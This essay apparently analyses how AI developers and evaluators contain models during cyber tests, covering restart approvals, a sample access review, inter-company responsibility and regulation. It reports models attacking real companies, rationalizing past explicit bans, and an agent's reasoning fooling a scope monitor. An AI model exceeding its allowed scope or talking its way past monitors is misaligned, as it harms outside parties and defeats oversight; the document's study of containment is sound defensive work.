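The prompt should state which targets, actions and network areas are in scope. Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false. If a model is told it has no access and then finds itself online, it may conclude that the internet is simulated. An instruction not to access the internet applies whether the internet is real or simulated.

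Clear instructions make a large difference to some models. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. But in other simulations, Anthropic's models sometimes rationalized breaking an explicit ban, for instance by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry wasn't really attacking it. Evaluators therefore can't rely on instructions as a substitute for closing the connection.

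### Approving the restart

Whoever approves a restart should see the results of these checks and not need the test's results for their own work. Each approval should cover one environment and one model. OpenAI now decides on restarts separately for each workload, with conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. When Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning, it kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand.

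Even after careful checks, the first runs should be few enough for people to read in full. OpenAI restarted on 7 July, two days after it found its package service compromised, and agents were online again the next day. A small first batch might not have prevented that, but fewer agents could have found the opening, and staff would have had fewer records to read.

### One request from start to finish

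Suppose a team runs a cyber range that allows downloads only from approved software sources. A new checkpoint arrives, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and the old approval expires. The team asks for open internet access, pointing out that 6 of the last model's 40 attempts failed because a software package was missing, and that a real attacker would have the whole internet. No test of the new checkpoint starts until the review is over, but older models continue under their existing approvals.

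The reviewer breaks the request into separate permissions.

| Request | Team's reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Download software | Six attempts failed without it | Saved copies of the missing packages and other common tools |
| Read documentation and security advisories | Attackers use them | Saved copies, without any solutions to this range |
| Open accounts and post code | Attackers can | Refused, but the team may build a simulated code-sharing site |
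| Turn off the hacking filters | They would end the test | Approved, with a scope monitor |
| Double the token limit | The old limit may hide ability | Postponed until staff have read the first runs |

The new setting is stricter than the old one because the model no longer contacts any live software source. It should also fix the problem that led to the request.

An engineer then tries to reach outside addresses from the test machines and fails, as intended. Another solves the range by the planned route, using only the saved tools, and confirms that the command to quit works. The new checkpoint spends a day under supervision trying to escape the sandbox, which is inside a second one, and finds no way out.

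Staff also stage five violations to test the monitor. It misses one in which the agent insists in its written reasoning that an outside address is part of the exercise. The engineers add a second check that excludes the agent's reasoning, and a network rule that ends the run if the agent tries to connect outside. They repeat the test with five new violations, and the monitor stops all of them.

A security engineer approves ten runs. The staff read them and find that one attempt failed because a package was still missing, and that the monitor wrongly stopped another. They add the package and correct the monitor's list of permitted targets. The engineer then approves 50 more runs at the old token limit.

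The new entry in the containment record lists the checkpoint and the assumption that the model cannot reach any live outside system, even if it tries. Any outside connection would disprove that assumption and stop every run. The approval expires after the 50 runs or ten weeks, whichever comes first. It expires sooner if a new checkpoint arrives, or if anyone raises the token limit or changes the network, the saved copies or the monitor.

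The team still thinks the score will be too low, so the reviewer lets it ask again if more than one in ten failed attempts failed because the model lacked something on the live internet. The team can then request that particular resource. When the team publishes the score, it also states that the model had no live internet access and how many runs the monitor stopped.

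## Who decides when several organisations share a test

The team, the reviewer and the engineers in that example could all have worked for one organisation, but many real tests involve three. A developer supplies the model with its filters off, an evaluator runs the test, and another company may have built the environment. Each knows something the others need. The developer knows how capable the model is and how it behaved in training, the evaluator knows what the test permits, and the builder knows what the machines connect to.

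One organisation can fill several of these roles. AISI built and ran its own cyber ranges, and OpenAI filled all three roles in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI's teams failed to combine their warnings. When different organisations hold the roles, such warnings also have to pass between companies that keep secrets from one another.

### What Anthropic and Irregular believed

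Anthropic blamed Claude's unintended internet access on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" of Irregular's machines. A misconfigured machine has settings its operator didn't intend, whereas in a misunderstanding the machine may work exactly as its operator intends while the customer expects something else. An operator who tested that second machine would find nothing wrong, unless the two companies had written down what the test should show.

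Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's search in July, which fits a misconfiguration better than a misunderstanding. Irregular also calls the internet access unintentional. But its first lesson is about communication, and it plans to agree each test's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers in writing. Neither company has explained what the misunderstanding was.

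Irregular varies the parameters between experiments and considers controlled internet access critical for some realistic tests, so access could differ from one test to the next. Anthropic ran most of its own cyber evaluations offline, so its staff may have assumed that Irregular had turned off internet access, while Irregular's engineers may have assumed that any customer with special requirements would mention them.

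Two companies can be worse at checking than one. Suppose an engineer with sole responsibility would find an open connection 80% of the time. If two companies each check that carefully and independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each relies on the other and checks half as often, each finds it 40% of the time, and both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 20% for the single engineer.

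An outsider cannot tell from Irregular's account whose job it now is to check the connection, though Irregular's customers may have learned more in private. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that the account gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the fixes and sets no criteria for verifying them. He also finds three competing explanations in it for the clash between the fictional company's name and a real one: human error, a domain too obscure to notice, and the constant registration of new domains. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's remedies, would directly address only the last.

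Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for a developer, because only the developer can decide whether to hand over a model without filters. But Anthropic can't inspect a partner's network without permission, so it needs an agreement that gives it evidence about that network.

### What an agreement should assign

On 31 August, Anthropic published conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It first described these as practices it had asked partners to commit to, but in September it called them requirements. They apply to cyber evaluations in which partners use their own sandboxes, agents or surrounding software, and Anthropic says it follows them too. The conditions cover in detail how to set up a test but are less clear about who makes the decisions.

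| Decision | Who should make it | Anthropic's published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the environment sealed? | The builder tests it, and the developer checks the evidence | Someone must verify it before every evaluation |
| Is the new model stronger? | The developer tells the evaluator and the builder | No duty to tell them, but the model must first try to escape |
| Should a run stop? | Any party may stop it, and the evaluator must if the model leaves its scope | The evaluator's monitor ends the run and alerts a person |
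| May tests restart? | The builder and the developer both have to agree | Not addressed |
| Who else needs a warning? | The builder tells its other customers | Not addressed |

Because Anthropic addresses its conditions to partners, the partner presumably verifies the isolation, and the developer would still be relying on the partner's word. A safer agreement would have the partner send the developer a record of its failed attempts to reach the internet from the test machines. The developer can enforce this without entering the partner's network. Anthropic, for example, could withhold its API keys until it has the record.

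The developer usually learns first that a new model is stronger, but may not want to reveal the abilities of an unreleased product. Without sharing a score, it could tell the evaluator whether the model is better at hacking than any model previously tested in that environment, and whether it has been involved in a near miss. In July, a duty to disclose this would have required OpenAI to warn AISI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators also need to pass on what they learn, since a test may provide the first evidence that a model is too capable for its environment.

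Anthropic requires that the model first try to escape. This partly makes up for the lack of notice, because it tests the barrier against the model it has to contain. It does not help if the evaluator has opened the connection on purpose.

Stopping a run should be easier than restarting it, because a mistaken restart may expose outsiders to an attack, while a mistaken stop only wastes some testing time. Any party should therefore be able to stop a run, but one of them should also be required to, or each may wait for another to act. The evaluator is the natural choice because it watches the test. A developer can cut off a model that it hosts, but only once it knows something is wrong. OpenAI says that AISI contained its incident on 28 July and told the company about it on 3 August. For those six days, OpenAI did not know to check whether Sol was behaving similarly in other tests.

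*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The agencies say an incident has occurred when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies or controls. Including implicit policies is useful because the prompts at Irregular set no limits on where Claude could search. But two companies can hold different implicit policies without realising it, so they should write down whose rules apply and who counts as the operator.

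The last row of the table matters most when several developers use the same builder. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it first found signs of internet access. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI could have kept using the faulty environment for six days after Anthropic had reason to distrust it. Only the builder knows which other customers depend on the same machines, so the first customer should tell the builder as soon as it suspects a fault. The builder could then warn the others without saying who found it.

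Confidentiality can delay disclosure. Irregular held back its public account until its affected customers had commented. It now wants clearer ways for organisations to share information, including a framework, set up in advance, for sharing model transcripts. OpenAI has promised a review of outside testing that also covers scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification. An agreement needs little beyond these topics, but OpenAI did not mention who approves restarting a test.

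### Terms for a government evaluator

A developer can end its contract with a commercial partner, but a government evaluator works for the public and may report findings the developer dislikes. In practice, the developer still has considerable leverage. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, and changing that would require legislation.

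This access proved fragile in the autumn. On 25 September, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House had asked American developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them. It reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

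A developer can therefore attach almost any condition to access. Anthropic's conditions cover "every organization" that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, which, read literally, includes AISI. A developer can reasonably ask any evaluator for evidence that the environment is sealed, a justification for any internet access, a monitor that can stop a run, and prompt notice of incidents. None of these conditions affects what the evaluator may conclude about the model.

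Other conditions would compromise the test, such as letting the developer veto particular tasks or decide when the evaluator publishes, because the developer would then control an examination of its own product. Even a reasonable safety condition can become an excuse for delay if the developer alone judges whether the evaluator has met it. A third party acceptable to both sides could judge that instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would be a plausible choice for AISI, since it supported the institute's security work before most testing resumed.

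AISI cannot impose terms on developers. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, and that it hopes to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards. If a developer refuses to say how much stronger its new model is, AISI can decline to run the test with the filters off. Declining protects outsiders, but the public then learns less about the model.

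### When the team that needs the results judges the risk

Anyone who depends on a test's results has an incentive to judge the environment safe enough. Irregular says its customers typically need results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. A check that takes a day would use a third to half of that time. The escape attempts that Anthropic now wants before each evaluation will be hard to fit into such a schedule unless customers allow extra time. Irregular also earns its money from the developers it would be delaying.

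AISI is a government institute with no product to release, but its researchers wanted realistic results, and AISI itself had judged the open connection acceptable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, criticises developers more broadly for deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It says that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

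Insiders can reply, with some justification, that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge the risk. Ordinary security tools cannot distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, so someone unfamiliar with the test could stop it for no reason, or approve it after checking the wrong things. The developer may also be the only one to have seen how a new model behaves.

That reply is convincing for questions that take close knowledge of the model, such as whether it would attack a stranger. It is weak for questions such as whether a test machine can reach the internet, which a competent network engineer can check. That check mattered most at Irregular, and insiders did not make it despite their expertise. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it offered testing services.

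An evaluator can divide the work so that the test team explains what the model can do, and an independent reviewer checks the barriers and makes the decision. If a default depends on the model's restraint, the reviewer should treat that as a reason to refuse it, because an outsider cannot check that restraint.

Outsiders can also gain the missing knowledge if they stay long enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes dedicated examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and the examiners would check that companies had those safeguards in place. Examiners who worked at a developer all year would understand its tests far better than a team that visited for a week.

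But government examiners may come under political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the small federal division that assesses new AI systems has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff report to the White House, which raises doubts about their independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a different check, in which the UK Accreditation Service would certify private testing firms against requirements that AISI helped to write. A developer would then know that a certified firm has sound procedures, but somebody would still have to check the particular machines before each test.

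### Auditors, courts and regulators

Four outside checks were under way or planned in early December 2026.

| Check | Status | Could it compel a review of a containment default? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors and form internal safety teams | No, because the commitments are voluntary |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits start in 2028 | Perhaps, if the audits cover test environments |
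| California's suit against OpenAI | The state sued on 16 November | Yes, by court order or settlement, but only at OpenAI |
| European Commission's inquiries | Formal investigations may open in December | Yes, if the AI Act applies to these tests |

The companies in the first row are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They are acting under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Those standards could help a lot if they require auditors to list every place where a model runs without its filters, including partners' machines. A company that ignored an auditor's objection would be breaking a promise, but it would not be breaking the law. AISI and Irregular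 are not among the six, so an auditor would normally see their environments only through a developer.

Illinois's law is binding, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors compare a developer's conduct with its published safety framework, they may never examine a test environment, because most frameworks say little about test environments. The audit requirement also doesn't start until January 2028. At METR's latest doubling time, models will by then be able to complete tasks about twelve times as long as they can now.

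California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case could depend partly on what OpenAI's staff knew after the warnings of May and June. If the court rules against OpenAI, it could order the company to change how it runs tests. A settlement could require the same changes much sooner. Either would bind only OpenAI, though other companies would probably take note.

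In a suit based on foreseeability, a written record of safety assumptions or a log of near misses can show that a company foresaw the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down, which would make every kind of review harder. Courts could counter this by treating the absence of a record as evidence of carelessness.

The European Commission could reach more companies. Since August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the AI Act also lets the Commission request measures to reduce it and fine a provider that does not comply. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations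 of both could begin that month.

Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they intended closed simulations. The Commission can answer that the tests took place in real-world conditions once the models were attacking real companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic's argument succeeds, the Act will barely apply to the period when developers are most likely to run models without filters. Even if it fails, the Commission has no such powers over AISI, a British public body, or over Irregular, unless Irregular supplies a model of its own.

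When outside partners run a test, the developer already has a quicker way to compel a review, which is to withhold the model until the partner completes one. Nobody can use this method on a developer that tests its own model on its own machines, as OpenAI did in July.
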